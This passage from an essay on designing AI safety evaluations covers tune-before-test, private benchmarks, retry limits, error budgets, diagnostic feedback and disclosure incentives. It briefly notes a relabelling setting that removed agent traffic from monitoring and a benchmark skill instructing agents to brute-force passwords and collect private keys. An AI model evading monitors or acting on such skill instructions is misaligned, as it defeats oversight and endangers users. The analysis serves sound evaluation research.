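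Chen and colleagues prove that this game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium if overtaking the next model costs less than the gain in reward. In such an equilibrium, each developer would choose a fixed amount of training and have no reason to change it alone. The result leaves open whether there is an equilibrium in which developers choose their amount of training at random. It applies most readily to leaderboards where the models' scores are close, because a small improvement can then change the ranking.

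Their remedy is "tune-before-test", in which the evaluator trains every submitted model on the same task data before testing it. All the models then reach a point where further training brings little improvement. With enough common training, overtaking a rival is no longer worth the effort, so developers stop preparing specifically for the benchmark and the ranking reflects the models' underlying quality.

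Chen and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, to estimate how much extra training would change the models' ranking. They used model size as a stand-in for quality. Without common tuning, as few as 18 extra training steps could change the ranking. After 3,000 steps of common tuning, a change would take at least 384,668 more steps, or about three million training examples. The second figure is extrapolated from fitted curves, so its exact size means little, but it suggests that a modest amount of common tuning could remove much of the reward for a small private advantage.

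The evidence comes from one family of models, and the assumptions held less well on a few of the eight other benchmarks. The evaluator must also be able to train each model, which developers may not allow.

Tuning models before testing them raises a further problem for safety tests, because users get the developer's version, without the evaluator's tuning. Suppose one developer has carefully trained its chatbot to refuse requests for help with fraud and another has done nothing. If the evaluator trains both to refuse before testing them, they may score the same even though one is much safer in use. The policy can therefore remove the reward for real safety work along with the reward for gaming the test. It may be better suited to measuring dangerous capabilities, where the evaluator wants to know what a model could do after someone else has trained it.

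### A public design with private items

If an evaluator hides its test, buyers have to trust a result they can't check. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) proposes keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content includes the prompts, the answer key and the scoring rules. The design sets out what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

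Their main precedent is the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. AILuminate similarly publishes its hazard categories while hiding its official prompts.

AI tests are harder to keep secret than exams because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can record every prompt. The evaluator therefore has to keep replacing prompts or use a sealed environment like the one in the Gemini pilot described earlier.

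When test content is private, outside researchers can't reproduce the scores or check the answer key for errors. The evaluator may also have a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues give the example of Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards and also supplies training data to developers. Even if no test question leaks, the data it sells may resemble its tests closely enough to raise its customers' scores.

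Advocates of full openness argue that hiding any part of the test favours companies with inside access, and that evaluators should deal with leaked questions by continually adding new ones. Others argue that evaluators should keep everything secret because modern models can memorize so much. But the same paper acknowledges that, in related work on automated decisions, hiding the rule sometimes makes decisions less accurate, particularly when the designer doesn't know what people think the rule is. The hidden random draw has the same weakness.

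The proposal to publish the design partly conflicts with the theory of hidden tasks. Developers can learn from a detailed public design which hazards they can safely ignore, even if they never see a prompt. An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing broad categories, such as cyberattacks or fraud, and keeping the specific tasks secret.

The evaluator should still announce its pass mark, which the proposal would keep secret, because commitment depends on a public rule. If it wants to hide which weights it will use, it can announce the possible sets of weights in advance, choose one at random and reveal its choice with the results.

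An independent auditor could examine the private items under a confidentiality agreement, and the evaluator could publish the items when it retires them. Publication reveals little to a developer that has already recorded the prompts, although it may help that developer's rivals. After a sealed test, publication would show the developer the items for the first time, so a confidential audit is safer if the evaluator plans to use similar tasks again.

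## Theory: retries and resubmission

An evaluator that keeps its test items fresh must still decide what happens when a developer fails and wants to try again. Retries are useful because a careful developer may fail through bad luck, and a failed test often prompts a repair. But if developers can retry without penalty, an unsafe system can eventually pass by luck, and developers have less reason to prepare before the first attempt.

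### Passing by luck

Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe systems, and a developer keeps resubmitting an unsafe system after changes that don't affect its safety. With 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Retries can also inflate published scores. If ten submissions are equally safe and their scores differ only through normally distributed noise, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level. With a standard deviation of 4 points, a developer that publishes only its best result gains about 6 points on average without improving anything.

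Bertola (2024), in *Retake opportunities, pass probabilities and preparation for exams*, compares retaking a failed exam to repeating a COVID test until it comes back negative. Only those who fail try again, so retakes can offset bad luck but not a lucky pass. If everyone had to repeat the test, good and bad luck would tend to cancel out.

Luck helps even more if the developer is allowed to combine its best results from different attempts. Ling, Sen and Ziani (2026), in *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions*, study this practice in US college admissions, where it is called superscoring. Suppose a safety score averages results on fraud and cyberattacks, each with 10 points of noise. After two attempts with the same system, choosing the better complete attempt adds about 4 points on average, while combining the better fraud result with the better cyberattack result adds 5.6. If the developer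 changed its system between attempts, the combined score may not match any single version.

### Less preparation before the first attempt

If a developer has *n* attempts and a chance *p* of passing each one, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A small increase in *p* raises that chance by *n*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ times as much. With one attempt, this multiplier is always 1. With three attempts, it is 1.92 for a developer with a *p* of 0.2 and 0.48 for one with a *p* of 0.6. Allowing three attempts instead of one nearly doubles the weaker developer's incentive to prepare and roughly halves the stronger one's. Bertola shows that going from *n* attempts to *n* + 1 strengthens this incentive only if *p* is below 1/(*n* + 1).

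Bertola then lets students choose how much to prepare. When they do all their preparation before the first attempt, extra attempts generally reduce preparation but raise the chance of eventually passing. However, very weak students may prepare more, and very strong students may prepare so much less that they become less likely to eventually pass.

A simple example shows both exceptions. Suppose that being certain of passing a single attempt would cost a developer 99% of what a pass is worth, and that lower chances cost proportionally less. If the developer is allowed one attempt, it prepares enough to be certain of passing, but if it is allowed two, it prepares only enough for a 50.5% chance on each, and its overall chance falls to 75.5%. If certainty instead costs 120% of the value of a pass, the developer doesn't prepare at all when allowed one attempt, but when allowed two it prepares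 enough for a 40% chance on each and passes 64% of the time.

Most students lie between these extremes. In one of Bertola's calibrated examples, passing is worth 100 days of a strong student's time and each attempt costs one day:

| Attempts allowed | Chance of passing each attempt | Chance of passing eventually |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 97.4% |
| 5 | 58.4% | 98.7% |

The pass rate rises slightly while preparation falls sharply. With five attempts allowed, the student needs the fifth only 3% of the time, so an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the limit hardly matters.

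AI developers can usually improve a system between attempts. Bertola finds that when students can improve between attempts, extra attempts always raise their overall chance of passing, but they try early with little preparation and study more only if they fail. Among those who pass, the average chance of passing an attempt falls from 78% with two attempts allowed to 46% with five. Some students pass well prepared and others barely prepared, a pattern also seen in laboratory experiments with resits. Once buyers realize this, they value a pass less, which further weakens the incentive to prepare.

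### An error budget for all versions

In *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, Chettupalli and Dingari (2026) design a test that stays reliable however often someone resubmits. They apply it to agent skills, which are packages of instructions that an AI agent reads when a task requires them. A registry that wants to list only useful skills has an agent attempt the same tasks with and without each skill.

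First, the registry records a digital fingerprint of the skill. The tester then chooses a secret number and publishes a sealed commitment to that number and to the rules of the test. Later, a public source of random numbers produces a value that nobody could have known when the tester made the commitment, and this value and the secret number together determine the tasks. This prevents the skill's author from tailoring it to the tasks and the tester from picking tasks to suit the skill. Afterwards the tester reveals the secret number so that anyone can check the result.

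The tester runs the tasks in order and keeps score with imaginary bets. In a simplified version, the stake starts at 1, grows by 25% if the agent succeeds only with the skill, shrinks by 25% if it succeeds only without the skill, and otherwise stays the same. If the skill is useless, these bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore admit the skill as soon as the stake reaches 20, which takes at least 14 wins. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow such early stopping. In simulations, repeating a t-test after every task, at a nominal error rate of 5%, admitted up to 34.5% of useless skills. The full procedure also adjusts the size of the bets and uses a second series of bets to end hopeless tests early.

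Without the last part of the procedure, a useless skill would get a new 5% chance of passing with each resubmission. That part spreads a single 5% error budget over all versions of a skill. The first version gets 2.2%, the second 0.7%, the third 0.4%, and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%. In the simplified version of the procedure, the required number of straight wins rises from 14 to 18 on the first attempt, 23 on the second and 34 on the tenth.

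In simulations, a useless skill submitted 20 times passed at least once 42.4% of the time without the budget and 2.4% of the time with it. The first figure is lower than 64% because the betting test is cautious and wrongly passed useless skills on only about 2.7% of attempts. Chettupalli and Dingari also submitted a placebo skill five times to a live version of the gate, which rejected it every time. This is weak evidence that the budget works, because the placebo would have failed without it too.

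### What honest developers pay

The budget makes the test longer for a developer whose third version really is good. With an error rate of *a*, the test needs roughly log(1/*a*)/*K* tasks, where *K* measures how much evidence each task provides. If attempt *k* gets a share *q*ₖ of the total error budget *α*, the number of tasks is about

[log(1/*α*) + log(1/*q*ₖ)]/*K*

The second term is the price of protection against resubmission. Suppose a proportion *π*ₖ of honest developers produce their first good version at attempt *k*. The average price is lowest when the evaluator divides the budget in the same proportions, and it then equals *H*(*π*)/*K*, where

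*H*(*π*) = −Σ *π*ₖ log *π*ₖ

This is the entropy of the number of attempts, which measures how unpredictable that number is. If every honest developer succeeded the first time, the entropy would be zero. The evaluator could use the whole budget on the first attempt, and the protection would add no tasks to the test. If honest developers were equally likely to need one, two, three or four attempts, the entropy would be log 4, or 1.39. For the median skill in Chettupalli and Dingari's data, that adds about 23 tasks to a test of about 49.

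Chettupalli and Dingari prove that no gate that fixes its tests in advance can use fewer tasks to test the good version, apart from small constants. This count excludes the earlier failures, which often use up more tasks than the final test does.

This protection makes admission barely harder if the registry also limits the proportion of useless skills among all those it admits. This second limit becomes stricter as submissions accumulate. In simulations of registries that had already run 50 tests, it was stricter than the resubmission budget more than 99% of the time, so the budget made the test almost no harder to pass. But the test was already demanding by then. A skill that raised the success rate by 10 percentage points needed 437 tasks on average and still was not admitted 28% of the time. An evaluator that tests a few frontier systems a year probably wouldn't need such a strict overall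 limit, so the budget would have its full effect on how hard the test is to pass.

### From useful skills to safe systems

The gate certifies that a skill helps, but Chettupalli and Dingari warn that this is no evidence that the skill is safe. One skill in their benchmark told the agent to guess passwords by brute force and collect private keys, though its task required neither.

The statistical method carries over more easily. Suppose an evaluator wants to confirm that a system fails on fewer than 1% of prompts, and its true failure rate is 0.1%. The same formula gives about 445 prompts for a single test with a 5% error rate. With the budget, the first attempt needs about 570 prompts, the second 730 and the tenth 1,110. The 1% threshold stays the same, and only the amount of evidence required increases. An evaluator may be able to afford to double the length of an automated test but not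 the hours of outside experts.

The evaluator also has to decide which versions share a budget. This is hard in an open registry because authors can return under new names. Frontier developers are few and well known, but the evaluator still needs a rule for when a new model counts as a new submission.

Gaming is a more serious problem, because the budget limits only passes by luck. If a developer uses earlier attempts to tailor its system to the kinds of prompt in the test, the system really does better on the test, and the gate correctly certifies that it does.

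### Repeated tests of a developer that can fake

Cetemen and Dilmé remove luck from the problem and concentrate on faking. In their model of probation, the evaluator can look for a pass, which leads to approval, or a fail, which leads to rejection. A bad developer can pass only while it imitates a good one, and it can't fail during that time. To deter imitation, the evaluator must keep its testing within the limit

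*λ*ₚ(*H* − *V*) + *λ*_f(*V* − *F*) ≤ *c*

Here *λ*ₚ and *λ*_f are the rates at which the test would produce passes and fails, *H* and *F* are the values of approval and rejection to the developer, *V* is the payoff a bad developer expects from remaining on probation, and *c* is the monthly cost of imitation.

Suppose approval is worth 1, rejection is worth −1 and imitation costs 0.5 a month. If *V* is −0.5, the evaluator can look for fails at a rate of up to 1 a month, or for passes at up to about 0.33 a month. If *V* is −0.1, the limits are about 0.56 a month for fails and 0.45 for passes. Looking for fails is therefore more attractive when a bad developer has little left to lose.

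Without commitment, an evaluator that is already fairly sure approves or rejects the developer immediately. Otherwise it usually looks for only one kind of evidence at a time, and tests less intensively the longer it goes without a result. It eventually classifies every developer on probation correctly, but bad developers wait longer when it looks only for passes, and good developers wait longer when it looks only for fails. If imitation is easy and probation is burdensome, testing isn't worthwhile at all.

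An evaluator that can commit may do best by looking for passes at a constant rate of *c*/*H* and never rejecting anyone. In the example, a good developer then waits two months on average, while a bad one stays on probation forever. This resembles allowing unlimited retries at a limited rate, which keeps the gain from faking no higher than its cost. In other cases, the evaluator does best by searching for fails as intensively as it can while still requiring a pass for approval.

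Both policies are hard to sustain. The evaluator that looks only for passes must keep paying for tests even after a long period without a pass has made it almost certain that the developer is bad. Under the other policy, the evaluator must keep withholding approval even when the absence of fails has made it almost certain that the developer is good. Because a bad developer stays bad in the model, the model can't show how either policy affects repair.

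### Comparing retry rules

A good retry rule should stop lucky passes without discouraging a developer from fixing a failed system.

| Rule | Effect on lucky passes | Effect on honest repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on attempts | Limits their number | Gives no credit for repairs after the last attempt |
| Waiting period | Spreads them over a longer time | Delays credit, unless the repair takes as long anyway |
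| Fee | Makes unlikely passes unprofitable | Costs little if a pass is likely, but weighs more on small firms |
| Fresh items | None | Rewards general repairs and exposes narrow ones |
| Rising burden of proof | Limits their total probability | Makes the test longer |
| Publication of every attempt | Lets buyers allow for them | Leaves a visible record of failure |

With a 5% error rate, a cap of two attempts keeps the chance of a wrong pass just below 10%. But after two failures, the test gives the developer no reason to make a third version, which is a serious drawback if the developer can deploy the failed system anyway. Bertola describes a softer rule at British universities, which typically allow one resit but limit the mark to a basic pass. An AI evaluator could similarly reserve its top grade for systems that pass the first time. A repaired system could still earn a pass, but buyers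 couldn't tell if it was excellent.

A waiting period encourages preparation by making an early pass more valuable. Bertola suggests delaying exam results for a similar reason. The evaluator could make the wait about as long as a real repair takes, so that it mainly slows developers that have changed nothing.

A fee can make useless attempts unprofitable. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) considers a company that knows its drug doesn't work and can run a trial for $10 million. If approval is worth $1 billion, a 5% chance of a wrong approval is worth $50 million, so the company runs the trial. The regulator could remove that profit by raising the cost of each trial to $50 million or reducing the error rate to 1%. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) credits Tetenov (2016) with the idea of tying the standard of evidence to the cost of a trial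 and the benefit of approval. The same calculation applies to every resubmission, so the evaluator doesn't need to count attempts. A developer whose repaired system has a 90% chance of passing would still pay $50 million for an expected $900 million.

But a pass is worth much more to some developers than to others, and a fee high enough to deter the largest could exclude a start-up. Ling and colleagues show that a higher fixed cost of retaking raises effort before the first attempt, but that retake costs also favour richer students. In their superscoring simulation, 95% of the richest fifth of students retook the exam, compared with 47% of the poorest fifth. When the value of approval is unknown, *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) proposes making the reward depend on the strength of the evidence. A regulator could do this by granting broader licences for stronger evidence, but an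 evaluator that only publishes a mark has less room to do so.

Fresh items give an unchanged system another chance to pass by luck on each retry. But a developer that has merely blocked the prompts its system failed will do no better on new ones, whereas reusing the same items would reward that patch.

Publishing every attempt lets buyers judge how much luck was involved. *Best vs. All* (Kannan, Niu and colleagues, 2021) models college applicants, some of whom can take a test twice. If the test is right 80% of the time, a weak applicant has a 20% chance of passing with one attempt and a 36% chance with two if only the better result counts. If applicants must report every result, there is an equilibrium in which the college considers only the first, as if it allowed one attempt. This makes admissions more accurate and fairer to those who can't afford a retake.

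That model, however, assumes that applicants' ability never changes. After a repair, the first result no longer describes the current system, and if buyers looked only at that result, developers would have no reward for fixing it. The evaluator should therefore publish what the developer changed alongside each result. Ling and colleagues propose subtracting the average gain from luck for a given number of attempts, but this could penalize a developer whose score rose because of a real repair. Publication also fails if developers can test in secret and reveal only their best version, as some did on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes.

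Of these rules, a rising burden of proof does the least harm to honest repair, because a developer can always return and faces the same safety standard each time. It works best with fresh items, which make narrow patches less useful. By itself it doesn't stop developers from submitting early and preparing only after they fail. To discourage this, the evaluator could charge them for the cost of each test. Later tests are longer, so the fee would rise with each attempt, and a developer that prepared well enough to pass the first time would pay the least.

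## Theory: detailed feedback for the developer and a summary for the public

A developer whose system has failed a test needs to know what to repair before trying again. Diagnostics make the repair easier. But they can also show the developer how to remove the reported failures without fixing the cause, so the evaluator has to decide how much detail to give.

### Repairing the cause or patching the failures

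Suppose there are 100 equally common ways to ask a chatbot for help with fraud, and a single weakness in its training makes it comply with 40 of them. The test samples ten of them and finds four failures, but a pass requires zero. A pass is worth $10 million to the developer, and blocking one known failure costs $0.1 million. Correcting the weakness costs $5 million if the developer sees the failed prompts, $6 million if it knows only that the problem is fraud, and $12 million if it knows only that the system failed, because it then has to search every hazard in the test.

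| What the evaluator reports | Response if the retest reuses the items | Failures left | Response if the retest uses new items | Failures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall result | Does nothing | 40 | Does nothing | 40 |
| Failure category | Corrects the weakness | 0 | Corrects the weakness | 0 |
| Exact prompts | Blocks four prompts | 36 | Corrects the weakness | 0 |

Disclosing the exact prompts does harm only when the retest reuses them. If the retest uses new prompts, a patched system still fails on 36 of the 100 ways to ask, so its chance of passing ten new ones is below 1%. Disclosing the exact prompts is then slightly better than disclosing the category, because it would also persuade a developer for which a pass is worth only $5.5 million.

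But new items must come from a wide enough range. If the evaluator knows only 20 of the 100 ways to ask, and the chatbot fails on eight of those, three rounds of exact reports reveal about seven of the eight. The developer can soon pass for $0.8 million with 32 failures left. If a category report tells the developer only that the problem is fraud, the developer might block the whole subject, including questions from victims, so the evaluator should also test harmless requests.

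Diagnostics can prompt quick repairs. In March 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing how the company monitors its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed one bug, which had left some agent activity unmonitored, less than 24 hours after METR found it. METR also found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic, which removed it from monitoring entirely. A developer could patch such a flaw by locking the setting, but a deeper repair would stop the monitor from depending on labels that are so easy to change.

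### When patching becomes too cheap

Diagnostics can reduce the effort needed for patching more quickly than the effort needed for real repair. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when this removes the incentive for real work. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities, and an evaluator scores the results without seeing the effort. Their example is a student who can study, which raises both test and homework scores, or cheat on the test or the homework separately.

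Suppose a developer faces two safety tests. A month of real safety work adds two points to each score, while a month of patching adds three points to only one. If only one test counted, the developer could raise its score faster by patching. But if both tests count equally, real work adds four points a month in total and patching adds three.

Now suppose that exact failure reports raise the yield of patching to five points a month. The developer can match a month of real work by patching each test for 0.4 months, and it has a fifth of the month left over to raise its scores further. No choice of weights can prevent this. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that no other scoring rule can either, as long as it never penalizes better results. If real work adds *a*₁ and *a*₂ points on the two tests and patching adds *p*₁ and *p*₂, the evaluator can get the developer to do only real work when

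*a*₁/*p*₁ + *a*₂/*p*₂ ≥ 1

The reports lower this sum from 4/3 to 4/5. If the reports also raise the yield of real work from two points to three, the sum is 6/5 and the evaluator can reward real work again. Adding a third test of the same kind has the same effect, because the developer would have to patch each test separately. An evaluator that wants to give detailed diagnostics should therefore use several tests that real safety work improves together. The evaluator would have to estimate these yields, which the model treats as known.

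### Hidden rules and wrong guesses

Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that an evaluator can keep its scoring rule secret for long, since outsiders can infer the rule from its decisions. Wrong guesses about the rule also do damage.

In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study people who change their features to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. They define the price of opacity as the extra error a decision-maker makes when people respond to their own estimate of its rule instead of the real one. This price can be high even when the estimate is good. In the earlier faking example, true safety was spread evenly from −3 to 3, and a mark of 2 let the evaluator approve exactly the systems that met its requirement of 0. If developers wrongly believe the mark is 1.9, those with systems between 0 and 1.9 fake just enough to reach 1.9, and all of them fail.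 The evaluator then wrongly rejects a third of all systems, although only one in sixty lies between the two marks.

The price of opacity can also be negative, because wrong guesses sometimes cancel the evaluator's own errors. Ghalme and colleagues treat every change as gaming, so their result is about how accurate decisions are and doesn't show whether secrecy makes systems safer.

*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models people who can actually improve. Each group learns about a hidden scoring rule from its peers and so understands only part of it, and the evaluator chooses the rule that produces the most total improvement. In one example, the accurate weights on three features are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group understands the first and third features, and the other the second and third. Accurate weights produce a total improvement of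 1.11. Equal weights of the same overall strength produce 1.15, because they put more weight on the third feature, which both groups understand.

The rule that is best for all groups combined can leave one group worse than it started. This can happen when the groups have different costs and changing one feature also changes another. For example, a developer that learns only that long answers lose points might shorten its chatbot's answers so much that the safety warnings disappear. Gaps in information alone don't cause this. Bechavod and colleagues prove that no group gets worse if one group's costs are a multiple of the other's. They prove the same for any costs if everyone knows the full rule and the evaluator uses accurate weights.

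Vague hints carry a similar risk. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) finds that gaps between groups can grow without limit as a hint gets noisier if people take it at face value, but stay bounded if people weigh it against what they already believed. These results strengthen the earlier case for publishing the standard and the scoring rule even when the test items stay hidden.

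### Limiting what each score gives away

Scores can leak information about hidden items even if the evaluator never reports a failed prompt. Suppose a test has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, and a participant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. About half of the sets score slightly above 50% by luck. If the participant takes a majority vote of those sets on each item, the resulting answers score about 61% on the same items but still 50% on new ones.

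Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a rule for machine learning competitions that resists this attack. It publishes a new score only when a submission clearly beats the participant's previous best. Let *e*ₜ be the error rate of submission *t* on the hidden items, *R*ₜ the published error rate and *η* the smallest improvement that counts:

- If *e*ₜ < *R*ₜ₋₁ − *η*, then *R*ₜ is *e*ₜ rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*.
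- Otherwise, *R*ₜ = *R*ₜ₋₁.

With an *η* of one percentage point, a first version with an error rate of 12.3% gets a published score of 12%. A second version at 11.4% gets no new score, and a third at 10.7% gets 11%. The published score can improve only about 100 times, however many versions the developer submits, which limits what the developer can learn about the items.

Blum and Hardt prove that with *k* submissions, *n* items and a suitable *η*, the published score is very likely to stay within a constant multiple of

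(log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3)

of the true error rate of the best version so far. When a leaderboard publishes nearly exact scores, the error can grow in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), which is much faster as submissions accumulate. Blum and Hardt also reran 1,785 submissions from a real competition using a version of the Ladder that sets *η* automatically, and the rankings barely changed.

The Ladder protects only against fitting a system to a fixed set of items by trial and error. It doesn't stop a developer from training on similar prompts, and it doesn't help if the evaluator also hands over the failed items. (The error budget for resubmissions solves a different problem, because it assumes new items for every attempt.) A participant with several accounts can also extract more information. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of items needed for a given accuracy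 grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

The guarantee is also loose for safety tests. With 20 submissions and 12,000 test items, the size of AILuminate's hidden set, the formula gives an error bound of about ten percentage points before multiplying by its constant factor. This is a worst-case bound, but it is too loose to certify a violation rate below 0.1%. The Ladder can also withhold credit for real repairs, like the one that took the error rate from 12.3% to 11.4%. Blum and Hardt leave open whether requiring a clear improvement leads participants to submit better work.

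A second method lets developers ask more detailed questions. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a reusable holdout, which is a hidden data set that an analyst can consult many times. An AI evaluator with practice prompts and hidden prompts could adapt it as follows, for example when a developer asks how often its latest version gives dangerous medical advice:

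1. The evaluator compares the failure rate on the practice prompts with the rate on the hidden ones.
2. If they differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the practice rate, which the developer already knows.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the hidden rate with some random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget is gone, it stops answering.

A developer can ask a very large number of questions if its repairs work equally well on both sets, but it soon uses up its budget if it patches only the practice prompts. The number of hidden items needed for reliable answers grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions and roughly with the square root of the budget.

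Dwork and colleagues tested the method on made-up data in which 10,000 variables had no relation to the labels. An analyst kept the variables that seemed to predict the label in both the training set and the hidden set. With 500 variables, the measured accuracy on an ordinary hidden set was over 63%, although the true figure was 50%. The reusable holdout, with a threshold of four percentage points, gave a valid estimate. But a threshold that wide would conceal a rare, severe failure. An evaluator that finds such a failure should report it directly and stop using that test item.

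### Telling the developer more than the public

An evaluator can also send the developer its full findings, publish a grade or short report, and release the details after a deadline. The public grade rewards safety, and the private findings make it easier to achieve.

Charnock and colleagues examine this choice for embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They assume that the developer receives the full findings first, and they compare four options for the public:

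| What the public learns | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Least risk of exposing weaknesses or trade secrets | No public pressure to act on the findings |
| That a review took place | Shows that some outside scrutiny exists | May create false confidence |
| A summary | Gives the main findings with less work and exposure | Outsiders can't check the evidence |
| A detailed report | Lets outsiders judge the evidence and the developer's response | Takes more work, and developers may refuse to take part |

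If an evaluator announces only that a review took place, the announcement is the same whatever the review found. This may reward a developer for hosting the review, but not for doing well in it. Some agreements could accidentally have the same effect. Charnock and colleagues discuss an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings, so that only the purpose and dates of the review are published. Such a clause may attract more developers, but it suppresses the reports that buyers most need.

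One proposal is for detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and the evaluator would say whether the removals affect its conclusions. Existing practice gives developers more control. When METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in July and August 2026, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the investigation. Few assessments have been completed, so the case for the proposal rests mainly on argument and on practice in other industries.

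A publication deadline gives the developer a reason to act on private findings. Suppose a repair costs $2 million, and the developer would lose $3 million in sales if a report listed the weakness as open but only $0.5 million if it listed it as fixed. If the findings stay private, the developer saves $2 million by not making the repair. If the evaluator will publish them in 90 days, fixing the weakness costs the developer $2.5 million in total, compared with $3 million for leaving it open. Immediate publication would show attackers the weakness before the developer could fix it.

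The evaluator should set the deadline before the test, because both sides may want to postpone publication once they see a serious finding. Some weaknesses will remain after any reasonable deadline. The evaluator could then publish their category and severity and say that they remain unfixed, while withholding the prompts that exploit them. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators recommend repair periods and check the results afterwards, and that serious unresolved problems go to the developer's board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body.

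### What a public warning tells competitors

Some findings are sensitive because of what rivals can infer from them. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and chooses whether to publish a warning. The warning helps defenders reduce the risk, for instance by patching software. A rival also learns from it that racing ahead is dangerous and that the laboratory has probably made progress worth catching up with.

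In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced, and the rival gains by speeding up its research if it thinks the chance that a laboratory is advanced is above 60%. Advanced laboratories have more to lose from a faster rival, so only 18% of them publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others. As a result, 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and keeping to its plans. It speeds up after about 61% of warnings.

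| | Rival speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Public warnings only | 60.6% | −0.02 |
| Public warnings only, with a larger reward for warning | 100% | +0.08 |
| Public warnings and a confidential channel | 8.3% | −0.16 |

In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk when there is no outside reward. The laboratory would also suffer from an accident, so it warns only if the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. A reward leads to more warnings but also makes the rival speed up more often. A small reward can still reduce risk if the laboratory has little to lose from an accident.

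In the example, the confidential channel reaches defenders but not the rival, and it prevents two thirds as much risk as a public warning. Advanced laboratories can use it to avoid provoking the rival. If the rival sped up after more than 8.3% of public warnings, all advanced laboratories would switch to the confidential channel. Public warnings would then come only from laboratories that aren't advanced, so the rival would have no reason to respond.

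If an outside evaluator publishes every finding, the laboratory can no longer choose to stay silent. With Ding's numbers, 70% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, the rival would always speed up, and the probability of an accident would rise by 0.2 points. Sending every finding to defenders through the confidential channel would lower that probability by 0.4 points.

These figures illustrate a mechanism but aren't estimates of its size. The argument for confidentiality applies when a finding reveals progress that rivals don't already know about and could still match. The rate at which a chatbot gives bad medical advice reveals little about such progress, so the evaluator can publish it. Confidentiality also achieves little if the developer advertises its progress anyway. In April 2026, Anthropic published summaries of Claude Mythos Preview's capabilities along with its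 warning that the model had found serious software vulnerabilities. Ding notes that we can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. But OpenAI has reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

The detailed feedback must also stay confidential. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who work with several companies may inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another. An evaluator could assign different staff to competing developers, although few people have the necessary expertise.

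## Theory: voluntary testing and reputation

The discussion so far has mostly assumed that the evaluator tests every system. But many AI developers can decline a safety test, or take it and withhold a bad result. A developer will stay silent whenever the result would make users think less of its system than they do with no result, so a disclosure policy also affects which developers take part.

### What users infer from silence

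Suppose four developers have systems with safety levels of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each knows its own level and can prove it with a free test, and users pay for the safety they expect. If no developer discloses a result, users pay the average, 2.5, so the developer at 4 does better by disclosing. Users then pay the other three their average, 2, so the developer at 3 discloses as well. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the developer at 2 also discloses, and users can work out that the last developer is at 1.

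Grossman and Milgrom each published this "unravelling" argument in 1981. If it held for AI, safety tests wouldn't need to be compulsory, because users would treat silence as the worst possible result. But fairly small changes to the example stop the process halfway:

| Change to the example | Who discloses | What silence earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 3 and 4 | 1 |
| The test costs 0.6 | 3 and 4 | 1.5 |
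| Three quarters of users assume an untested system is average | 3 and 4 | 2.25 |
| Each developer has a 50% chance of having no result | 3 and 4, if they have a result | 2.17 |

When the test costs 0.6, the developer at 2 would keep only 1.4 after paying, so it prefers silence. Naive users make silence even more attractive, and laboratory experiments have measured how common this naivety is. In the last row, users can't distinguish a developer that has no result from one that is hiding a bad one. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, credit Dye (1985) with that argument.

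Dye's argument applies well to AI because outsiders rarely know which tests a developer has run. An evaluator could remove this uncertainty by listing every test it begins, whether or not the developer agrees to publish the result.

The right to hide results also weakens incentives. A developer can hide any result that would leave it worse off than silence, so all such results bring it the same reward. Exact scores then work much like lower censorship, which hides low scores and reveals the rest. This lowers effort in the standard case, where publishing every result would maximize it.

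### Certifiers that charge for their mark

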